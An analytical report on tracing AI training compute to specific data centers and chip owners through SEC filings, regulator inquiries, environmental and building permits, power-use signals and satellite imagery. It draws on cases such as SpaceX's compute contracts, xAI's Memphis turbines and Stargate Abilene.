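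The change is also easy to reverse. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. When SEC staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the Anthropic contracts with its prospectus, it replied that its business did not substantially depend on them. It said that if they ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It also cited either party's right to leave on 90 days' notice. As a result, the public has the companies' summaries of the contracts but not the contracts themselves, which might specify chips and buildings.

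By October the terms had changed. Anthropic's filing gave a ceiling of $120.5 billion through 2029. Neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX could have some of the capacity back by April 2027, so any label for these clusters should include the date it applies to.

SpaceX's other contracts show how widespread renting has become. The table combines Cape Fear Advisors' account of the Anthropic terms with details from Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) and The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

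| Customer | Monthly payment | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs, number not stated |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | About 110,000 Nvidia chips |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | From June | Nvidia GB300 |
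| Unnamed | $1.11 billion | From December 1, 2026 | Not stated |

Google is hard to classify as an owner or a renter. It designs its own chips, rents them to Anthropic and now rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the SpaceX deal would help the company meet demand, so some of the capacity may go to Google's own customers. The final user could therefore be a company that SpaceX's filings don't mention.

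News reports of these filings contain errors about dates. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) gives October 2025 as the start of payments, which would mean 45 months of payments totaling about $41 billion. But the article gives a total of about $30 billion, which fits 33 months of payments starting in October 2026. The $38.7 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.

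### Who signed the $13.3 billion contract?

The unnamed contract in the table became public in September 2026, when SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference about a new deal worth $1.11 billion a month, or roughly $13.3 billion a year. He did not name the customer or the site. The News International mentions speculation that the customer is OpenAI, based on weak evidence that SpaceX and OpenAI are connected through the coding company Cursor.

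Anthropic is the more likely customer. At the June rate, its 35 full months from July 2026 would cost $43.75 billion, plus a reduced fee for May and June. The draft that Reuters saw at the end of September put the ceiling at $84.5 billion, about $40 billion above that total. A three-year contract at $1.11 billion a month would add $39.96 billion, and SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years. The start date is also consistent with Anthropic's expectation of receiving its full SpaceX capacity in December.

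The match isn't conclusive, however. SpaceX reported that "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, which Cape Fear Advisors calculates as about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that Customer B is Anthropic. If so, Anthropic was already paying well above the June rate before December and must have added other capacity. The $84.5 billion would have to cover that capacity too, so the figures would no longer match neatly. The October total of $3.1 billion a month is also more than the June contract and the unnamed one would total together.

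The evidence that Customer B is Anthropic is stronger. Customer B buys computing power, and among the contracts SpaceX has made public, only Anthropic's was large enough. Google's payments did not begin until October, and Reflection AI's would come to less than half a billion dollars a quarter. Anthropic's amended filing also puts its short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a quarter, which almost exactly matches SpaceX's revenue from Customer B if both figures refer to the third quarter. But the $13.3 billion contract starts in December, so Customer B's identity doesn't establish who signed that contract.

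Colossus 2 is the obvious candidate for the site of a contract starting in December, because SpaceX planned to bring more than a million GPUs online through that campus by the end of 2026, but no public statement confirms it. A careful analyst would list the customer in a database as probably Anthropic and the site as undisclosed.

Analysts can't work out the number of chips from the price either. Anthropic's June terms work out at about $3,850 per GPU per month and Google's at about $8,360. The rates probably differ because the contracts cover different chips or levels of service. At those rates, $1.11 billion a month would pay for between 133,000 and 289,000 chips.

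### Customers in CoreWeave's and Oracle's filings

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name that customer, which is why SpaceX could write "Customer B". CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, named Microsoft in its March 2025 prospectus as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. But even a named customer may not be the one using the computing power. Press reports in 2023 described Microsoft as renting from CoreWeave partly to provide enough computing power for OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's use would have appeared in CoreWeave's accounts as Microsoft's.

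OpenAI later signed with CoreWeave directly. In March 2025, CoreWeave reported contracts worth up to $11.9 billion, and two expansions that year raised the maximum to about $22.4 billion. These filings are strong evidence that OpenAI had access to CoreWeave's chips, but not that it used them to train any particular model.

In a June 2025 filing, Oracle reported a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, but did not name the customer. The following month, OpenAI announced a 4.5-gigawatt partnership with Oracle, and press reports linked it to the contract. The size and timing made the link convincing, but the filing alone would not have been enough to identify OpenAI as the customer.

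Oracle also disclosed $248 billion in lease commitments that had not yet started as of November 2025, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. At Abilene, Oracle leases the buildings but not the chips, so it is still the compute provider, although someone who searched the filing for "lease" might conclude that it was a renter.

### What competition authorities learned

Competition authorities can read the contracts that investors see only in summary. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their partnerships, using a power that doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. A year later, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

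FTC staff found that the agreements required developers to spend a large part of the cloud companies' investment on renting computing capacity from them. The cloud companies received shares or a portion of revenue in return for investing. Some agreements included exclusivity rights and discounted computing. The cloud companies could also obtain sensitive technical and business information about the developers. These findings are stronger evidence than a "partnership" announcement because the FTC could compare the companies' statements with the signed agreements.

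Exclusivity is the most useful of these terms for attribution. If a developer has promised to use only one cloud, an analyst can name the provider for a training run without knowing where it took place. Microsoft had exclusivity over OpenAI's computing until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. An OpenAI run before then very probably used capacity that Microsoft supplied or approved, although another company may have owned some of the chips. The inference is much weaker for later runs.

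The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships as possible mergers and ended all three reviews without a full investigation. Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the legal size tests, and Google had not acquired enough influence over Anthropic. In the Microsoft case, which closed in March 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It took into account that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. In a 2024 paper on foundation models, the CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments connecting the same few technology companies.

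None of these inquiries was designed to identify which data centers trained which models. The CMA was deciding whether one company controlled another, a legal question that does not directly establish who owned the chips. The FTC's evidence mostly predates Stargate and the SpaceX contracts, and US law restricts what the agency can publish from companies' confidential answers. Its staff may know which clusters trained which models up to 2024, but outsiders have only what the FTC included in its report.

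### Compulsory reporting to governments

For about 15 months, the United States had a rule meant to collect almost exactly the information analysts lack. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than nearly any model had used at the time. The reports would cover training activities, security, possession of the finished model and the results of safety tests.

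Under a companion duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast networking. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs of that type or better, would almost certainly have met it.

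The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter on any training runs or computing clusters they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, and to answer follow-up questions. A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training large models. Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025.

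The government therefore collected some information, but the companies' answers never became public. The permanent rule would not have created a public register of clusters either, because the Defense Production Act, the law behind the survey, protects confidential business information from publication. The rule would have helped officials with attribution, but outsiders would have had only whatever summaries the department released.

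The reporting requirements in force in late 2026 are less useful for locating a training run. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish their safety policies. The law doesn't require any of them to identify the data center or the owner of the chips.

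The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when the computation used to train a model passes 10^25 operations, or when it becomes clear that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the computing resources, training time and energy used, which the Commission's AI Office can request. This documentation must include "other relevant details" of training, so the office could probably ask where a run took place. But the law doesn't specifically require a location or the name of a compute provider, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The summary of training content that developers must publish describes the data and doesn't have to cover computing resources.

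### From a contract to a training run

SpaceX's sentence about Grok 5 ties a particular model to a particular data center, which is rare in a securities filing. SpaceX was describing its own model at its own site. It has no similar reason to name any Claude model that Anthropic trains there, and it may not know of one.

The available evidence suggests that Anthropic is not using the SpaceX chips mainly for training. The Deep Dive reports that the original capacity would go mainly toward serving Claude subscribers. That plan dates from May, before Anthropic more than doubled its monthly commitment, and Anthropic could have changed the plan without telling investors. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the largest known compute rental from SpaceX contributed to a frontier training run.

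Payments to cloud providers are also hard to divide between training and inference. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Companies normally count the cost of serving customers as cost of revenue and training as research and development, so the 81% mostly reflects inference and doesn't show how much OpenAI depends on Microsoft for training. The share of total costs combines training and inference.

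Anthropic has made it even harder to infer from a contract which computing capacity a training run used. According to its filing, it spent years building software that distributes work among several cloud providers and four kinds of chip, including AMD GPUs. The schedule that records which of them were used to train a given Claude model is internal to Anthropic.

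## Power records and building permits

Securities filings often identify the companies in a deal but not the site, which local government records tend to identify. A company must by law apply to an agency before installing hundreds of diesel generators, and the application has to give an address and describe the equipment. These records are some of the best evidence that a site exists and of how large its owner expects it to become, but they rarely identify who will use the chips.

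### What a large site has to file

| Record | Who files it | When | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Facility owner or developer | Before installing generators or turbines | Number and rating of engines, emission limits, address |
| Building permit or registration | Building owner or its agent | Before construction or interior work | Floor area, estimated cost, planned dates |
| Water permit | Facility owner or a water supplier | Before altering streams or reusing wastewater | Coordinates, waterways, volumes |
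| Tax agreement | Property owner and local government | Usually before construction | Promised investment, location, deadlines |
| Utility or grid filing | Utility or grid operator | Before connecting a large customer | Requested load, start date, new lines and power plants |

Air permits are usually the most informative records. According to *Data Centers*, a page by Tennessee's environmental regulator (TDEC), the state's air program regulates only the data center equipment that pollutes the air, such as generators and turbines. Nearly every large data center has such equipment because it needs backup power. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

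How early a permit appears depends on the state. In Indiana, the Department of Environmental Management publishes a draft permit and takes comments for 30 days before it decides. Its *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) concerned Amazon's request to add just two generators and modify others at New Carlisle. In October 2024, Amazon applied to Maryland for a permit for 92 generators, and the state issued its *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* in 2026. Texas can be much faster. Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant at Abilene five months before Stargate's public announcement, and the state approved the plant in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

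Building records describe construction but contain little information about computing. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for one Abilene building lists 126,425 square feet, an estimated cost of $180 million (presumably excluding the chips) and a planned completion date of June 2027.

Water records are useful mainly for finding a site. In June 2026 IDEM (2026) published the coordinates of another Amazon project at New Carlisle, along with the ditches and streams it would affect. Water records occasionally name a user too. TDEC's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) describes a plant that would treat up to 13.5 million gallons of Memphis sewage a day and supply the water to xAI, a power station and a steel mill for cooling. That volume covers all three customers, so it can't be used to measure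 xAI's cooling needs.

Epoch AI has used a tax abatement agreement to research Crusoe's Goodnight site in Texas. Tax records could in principle help show who owns the chips, because Texas taxes business equipment, including servers, separately from buildings. But the owner's detailed declarations are confidential.

Utility filings are most useful for sites that draw their power from the grid. Utilities often have to justify new lines or power plants to a state regulator, but they may withhold the customer's name. When a site generates its own power, there is less evidence in utility filings and more in the site's air permits. Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven Stargate sites would use on-site gas plants.

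### From generators to megawatts

Amazon's first air permit at New Carlisle, which IDEM issued with its *Notice of Decision* (2025), is a good example of how to estimate a site's power. It authorizes 234 "critical" diesel generators with a capacity of 2,750 kilowatts each:

234 × 2.75 MW = 643.5 MW

Smaller generators for the water treatment system, offices and similar uses add about 11 megawatts. If Amazon sized the critical generators to carry the whole facility at its peak, the buildings they serve would draw no more than about 640 megawatts. Some of that goes to cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes a company like Amazon needs 1.2 megawatts in total for each megawatt of IT power, which gives about 536 megawatts for IT. The real figure would probably be lower, because engineers usually include spare generators in case some fail to start.

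This is an upper estimate for the buildings under one permit, and New Carlisle has two permits. IDEM issued the second in May 2025 for a different street address. An analyst who missed it would get about half of the 1,037 megawatts of IT power in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

Counting every generator in the permit applications overestimates the site's current power. Amazon told a local television station that it had applied for 911 generators across the two campuses, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*. If they were all the large model, they could supply about 2.5 gigawatts, roughly twice what the site's current IT power implies. The total includes generators for buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch AI used a May 2026 permit application to project an expansion to 2.3 gigawatts of total power, and it expects the last of those buildings to open in March 2028.

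The more serious problem is that some sites have far less backup than they need to run at full load. Epoch AI warns that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that the first permits at Abilene covered 62 diesel generators and 10 gas turbines. The turbines have a total capacity of 360 megawatts, and Crusoe says they are only for backup. Floodlight doesn't give the diesels' rating, but if they were as large as Amazon's, they would add about 170 megawatts, for a total of 530. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's IT power alone at about 824 megawatts, so the supposed upper estimate would be more than a third too low.

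A training run can stop during a power cut and resume from a saved copy of the model, so a company may decide that backup power for all its chips isn't worth the cost. Low backup capacity is only a weak sign of training, however, because a site that serves users may also have little backup if the company can move their requests to another site.

Emission limits are an even worse guide to a data center's size than generator counts. Amazon says its New Carlisle generators run for about ten hours a year, mostly for tests, so their pollution has little to do with how heavily the chips are used. Companies also have a reason to keep their estimated emissions low enough to avoid stricter review. Floodlight found at least 38 Texas data centers with minor permits for on-site power, and more than half had estimated emissions just below a threshold for that review. One near San Antonio was allowed to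 emit 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and its threshold was 100 tons.

A large number of generators does not show that a site is used for AI. By the end of 2025, Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 generators for data centers, with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts, according to a report from the Breathe Project. Many of those data centers do ordinary cloud computing.

Companies don't always install what the permit describes. WVPE (2026), a local public radio station, reported that in June 2026 the Indiana Department of Environmental Management notified Amazon that two generators at New Carlisle were rated at 1,600 kilowatts, not the 1,500 it had approved. That difference is trivial for estimating the site's power, but in Memphis xAI ran dozens of turbines without a permit.

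### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, later called Colossus 1, on June 5, 2024. The head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, refused to give its location, citing "global security concerns", and city council members told NPR (2024) that they had heard about the project only that day or the night before. The site initially had a grid connection of just 8 megawatts, so xAI brought in gas turbines.

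The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents groups opposed to the turbines, asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits in August. The department had none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The department's position was that temporary turbines didn't need permits, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. An analyst relying on air permits would have found no evidence of a working power plant beside one of the world's largest AI clusters.

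In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Photographs taken on March 31 from a plane chartered for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) showed 35. Memphis mayor Paul Young then said that only 15 were running, so SELC arranged a second flight on April 23 with a thermal camera. (SELC's timeline lists the images under April 9 and April 24.) SELC counted more than 30 turbines in operation, and Willison (2025) cites 33, from The Guardian. Both counts contradict the mayor's statement, although a hot turbine isn't necessarily running at full power.

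According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the mayor and the chamber argued that the turbines were legal under an exemption for turbines that stay less than a year, while the health department's director said her agency had no jurisdiction over them. The chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that the site was now receiving 150 megawatts from the grid. About half of the operating turbines would stay to power a second phase of GPUs until another substation was ready that fall.

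On June 17 SELC gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. On July 2 the health department approved the 15 turbines. Accounts differ on when xAI removed the others. According to SELC's timeline, it did so after the notice, but according to a statement from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, it waited for the permit. A satellite image described in SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) helps to settle this. It showed at least 24 turbines on July 1, two weeks after the notice and one day before the approval, so xAI still had at least nine more than the permit would allow.

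The permit doesn't show how much xAI used the 15 turbines. SELC says the application would have let them run around the clock, while the Greater Memphis Chamber called them "secondary emergency backup". Both could be accurate if xAI planned to run the turbines less than the application would have allowed.

The turbines' capacity also didn't match the site's reported size. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* gave the data center's capacity as 150 megawatts, while the 35 turbines could generate about 421. Some of the difference was probably spare capacity, and some was for the second phase.

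xAI used unpermitted turbines again for Colossus 2, this time across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reaffirmed that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, a reporter's thermal drone images showed 15 unpermitted turbines running there, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The site had 27, and public records showed that at least 18 had been in use since November. Mississippi's regulator replied that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and that the EPA's rule had not changed this. In March it approved a permit for 41 turbines.

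The NAACP sued over the 27 turbines in April 2026. On October 19, a federal judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to have the case dismissed (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The judge has since rejected xAI's own attempt (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court had not decided by then whether xAI broke the law.

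The thermal images are strong evidence that Colossus 1 and the Southaven plant were generating power on particular days. They don't show whether the chips were training Grok or answering its users' questions.

### Shell companies, missing records and changed plans

A search for "xAI" would have missed some of the Memphis records. In April 2026 the Shelby County Health Department announced in its *Public Notice* (2026) that CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, wanted an operating permit and would reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The notice gives the address of Colossus 1 but doesn't mention xAI or SpaceX. Another affiliate, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven site.

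Many developers apply for permits through companies whose names don't identify the parent company. Google's data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, holds its air permit under the name Hatchworks LLC, as Green (2026) reports in *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators*. The applicant for a site in Michigan City was Lavendar Fields Holdings LLC, which ABC57's *IDEM approves air permit request for Michigan City data center* describes as a suspected shell for a large technology company. In Texas, a Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) record for interior work on a data center lists "DFW20C" as the project name and C1 Freestone 1, LLC as the owner. Analysts can sometimes identify the parent company by matching an address, phone number or contact name with other filings.

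The company named on a building permit may not own the chips inside, so a permit can't show whether capacity is rented or owned unless an analyst already knows how the building's owner is connected to the chips. At New Carlisle, the permit describes Amazon's subsidiary as the owner and operator of the data center, and Amazon also owns the chips. At Abilene, the state's building record lists Abilene DC9, LLC as the owner, gives an individual's name in the tenant field, and doesn't mention Oracle or OpenAI.

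Some records are also hard to find. Epoch AI notes that local governments differ in what they publish online, and for some sites they publish nothing. The minor permits that Texas issued for Abilene didn't require public notice. In Tennessee, Shelby County runs its own air program, so a search of the state's air permits would miss Colossus 1. Searching the county's permits as well would still miss the turbines that power Colossus 2, because they are in Mississippi.

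Plans can change after a company files them. SELC (2025) objected in May 2025 to a plan for up to 90 turbines at xAI's second Memphis site, but xAI built its power plant in Southaven instead. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. At Abilene, Crusoe applied for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators, which Floodlight described as an expansion of OpenAI's campus. Microsoft later took over the adjacent site, so an analyst who still assigned all of that power to OpenAI would probably be wrong.

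Permits are better evidence of what a company planned than of what is running now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used them to forecast when sites would open, and checked construction against satellite images. Many capacity commitments can't be connected to a site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that only 5.9 to 9.6 of the 15 gigawatts Anthropic had contracted by October 2026 were for specific data centers.

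### Whether electricity use can reveal training

Training causes unusual swings in power use because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and then start again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power draw can fall by 80% almost instantly during a pause. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so if 50,000 of them paused together, demand could fall by about 28 megawatts.

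The swings in power demand happen at several speeds. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) presents measurements from a GPU whose main power cycle repeated about every 20 seconds, with faster variations within each cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles per second within slower ones. It also suggests that inference causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

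This evidence comes mostly from individual chips or racks. The 2025 study measured a GPU, but its figures for a whole data center are synthetic, and *Forced Oscillations* notes a lack of real-world data on how data centers' demand fluctuates. It is therefore uncertain how easily analysts could detect a large training run from a substation's load if the same campus was also serving users. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognize than pre-training because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does in inference. Other industries also cause sharp swings in demand. An official at Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, has compared the load profiles of AI data centers to those of steel mills, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

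Ordinary electricity records are too coarse to show any of this. A meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would average 45 of the 20-second cycles into one number. An analyst would need measurements taken many times a second. The facility operator may have these, and the utility or grid operator may collect them at a substation, but such measurements aren't normally published for individual customers. If a site generates its own power, the utility may not detect the swings.

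Operators are also trying to remove the swings, because they can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. The batteries and filters in EasyRider spread a sudden change in a rack's power draw over 30 seconds or more. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a 10-kilowatt prototype that limits how fast the grid-side load changes, without any change to the training software. If such equipment becomes common, the utility's meter will no longer record the swings, which are the best evidence of training, and a steady load will be consistent with either training or inference.

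### Official energy surveys

Government energy statistics don't show which AI developer uses a data center's chips. The U.S. Energy Information Administration collects data on grid-connected power plants of at least one megawatt, including their owners and capacity, so its records can include a data center's gas plant. Utilities report their sales by broad customer class, such as commercial or industrial, which hides individual data centers. The agency began pilot surveys of data centers in 2026, but they cover energy use and equipment.

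The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report each year on their energy use, water use and other measures of efficiency. The reports identify the facility's owner and operator but don't have to name its customers, so a site that rented all its chips to one AI developer could comply without naming that developer. Outsiders can't look up the owner of a particular site either, because the European Commission publishes only aggregated figures.

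## Satellite, aerial and thermal images

Analysts use photographs from satellites, aircraft and drones to find out what a company has built, since permits record only what it plans to build. These images are more direct evidence than most filings or announcements, but they show only the outside of a building. Analysts can count the cooling units and generators, then infer the megawatts and chip numbers they publish from those counts. These estimates can be wrong by a large margin.

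### Finding and recognizing a data center

Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or someone else's database and then looks for the building. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While searching an Ohio business park for part of a Meta data center, they found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

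Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. The backup generators are plain rectangular boxes in rows beside the building. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, although in China it is often inside its own building.

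Any one of these signs can mislead, because a substation may serve a neighboring factory and some data centers have no visible fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, says that finding large data centers in images may not be feasible without a prior idea of where they are. A small data center inside an existing office or industrial building is even harder to recognize.

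### Resolution and dates

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table combines the two organizations' accounts of what analysts can see at each resolution.

| Resolution | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a free European satellite | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Substations, generators, cooling towers |
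| 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial and aerial images | The small fans on individual chillers |
| 3.5 m, thermal | HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 | Probably the heat of buildings and large equipment |

Analysts estimate power by counting cooling fans, which requires the sharpest images. These images can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, and clouds can block the view. Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for counting fans, but they are free and frequent, so analysts use them to date construction. If the land is untouched in one image and cleared in the next, clearing began between the two dates.

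The Federation's study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, used dated images to check announcements by the builder, Khazna. On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and images from May and June showed foundation work continuing. The metal framing was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, which fits the slower progress in the images.

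Images taken during construction sometimes show details that the roof will later hide. The Federation suggests that markings on an exposed foundation could reveal how many rows of server racks a hall will hold. However, workers install and test the servers indoors, so images are least informative about when a cluster becomes usable, the date that matters most for attribution.

### From fans to chips

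Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity in four steps. It begins with the heat that each cooling unit can remove. Its analysts collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. They multiply the capacity of one unit by the number of units in the image:

Cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

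Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much power they can draw. The cooling equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, and Epoch AI divides by a "cooling overhead" to allow for this:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

To get the power of the whole facility, it multiplies IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. It assumes a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless better evidence is available.

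The next step converts IT power into a number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for many servers. At that factor, a chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, and 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 57,000 such chips.

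Finally, it calculates performance and converts the result to H100-equivalents:

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is an H100's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI uses 8-bit figures because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling estimate. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

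144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is impressive for a measurement from the air, but the match confirms only the capacity of the towers. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power could be from about 175 to 210 megawatts. The permit also doesn't show whether Google has filled the building with chips.

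### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. In other cases, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data, so the percentages measure how well the model fits cases its makers already knew about. A better guide to a new site is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of IT power figures will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model gives 500 megawatts, there is a four-in-five chance that the true figure is between about 360 and 700 megawatts. The manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more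 or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts mistook large arrays of fans at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils instead of evaporating water, so they need many more fans than cooling towers to remove the same amount of heat. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might have missed a similar mistake that made a site look only 50% too large.

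The model can't produce a figure for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. This is a serious gap in studying rented capacity, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Analysts can still count finished buildings and take the capacity of each from permits or company statements. Cleanview, a commercial tracker of energy and data center projects, concluded from satellite analysis that New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026.

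Converting power to chips adds another error because the chips are indoors, so images don't show their type. Epoch AI usually infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then. Its figures imply about 810 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at Colossus 1 and about 1,180 at Colossus 2, which has newer chips. An analyst who got the power right but assumed the wrong generation could be off by almost half.

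Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI and computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about chip numbers, chip types or power consumption. The Federation replies that the images still allow broad estimates of capacity. Later evidence mostly supports the Federation on power capacity, and Heim and Pilz on chips.

### Six estimates for Abilene

Analysts can estimate the power of Stargate Abilene from more sources than they have for most sites. Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total facility power, some based on reports of the site's capacity and others on Epoch's own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent.

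The agreement among the six estimates is good evidence that no one has misidentified the cooling equipment, as happened at Fairwater. But across eight buildings, the lowest estimate implies about 1.1 gigawatts and the highest about 1.5, a difference larger than the whole of Colossus 1. The estimates are also not all independent if several are based on the same company's plans.

Epoch AI's error at Abilene came more from timing than from the capacity it estimated for each building. Its March 2026 entry listed 421 megawatts of IT power for the site, with four of the buildings complete and roofed but not yet confirmed to be operating. The other four buildings would provide almost exactly that much at 147 megawatts each and a PUE of 1.4. In April, Oracle put the capacity in operation at 200 megawatts, about half of Epoch's figure, though the estimate for each building may have been accurate.

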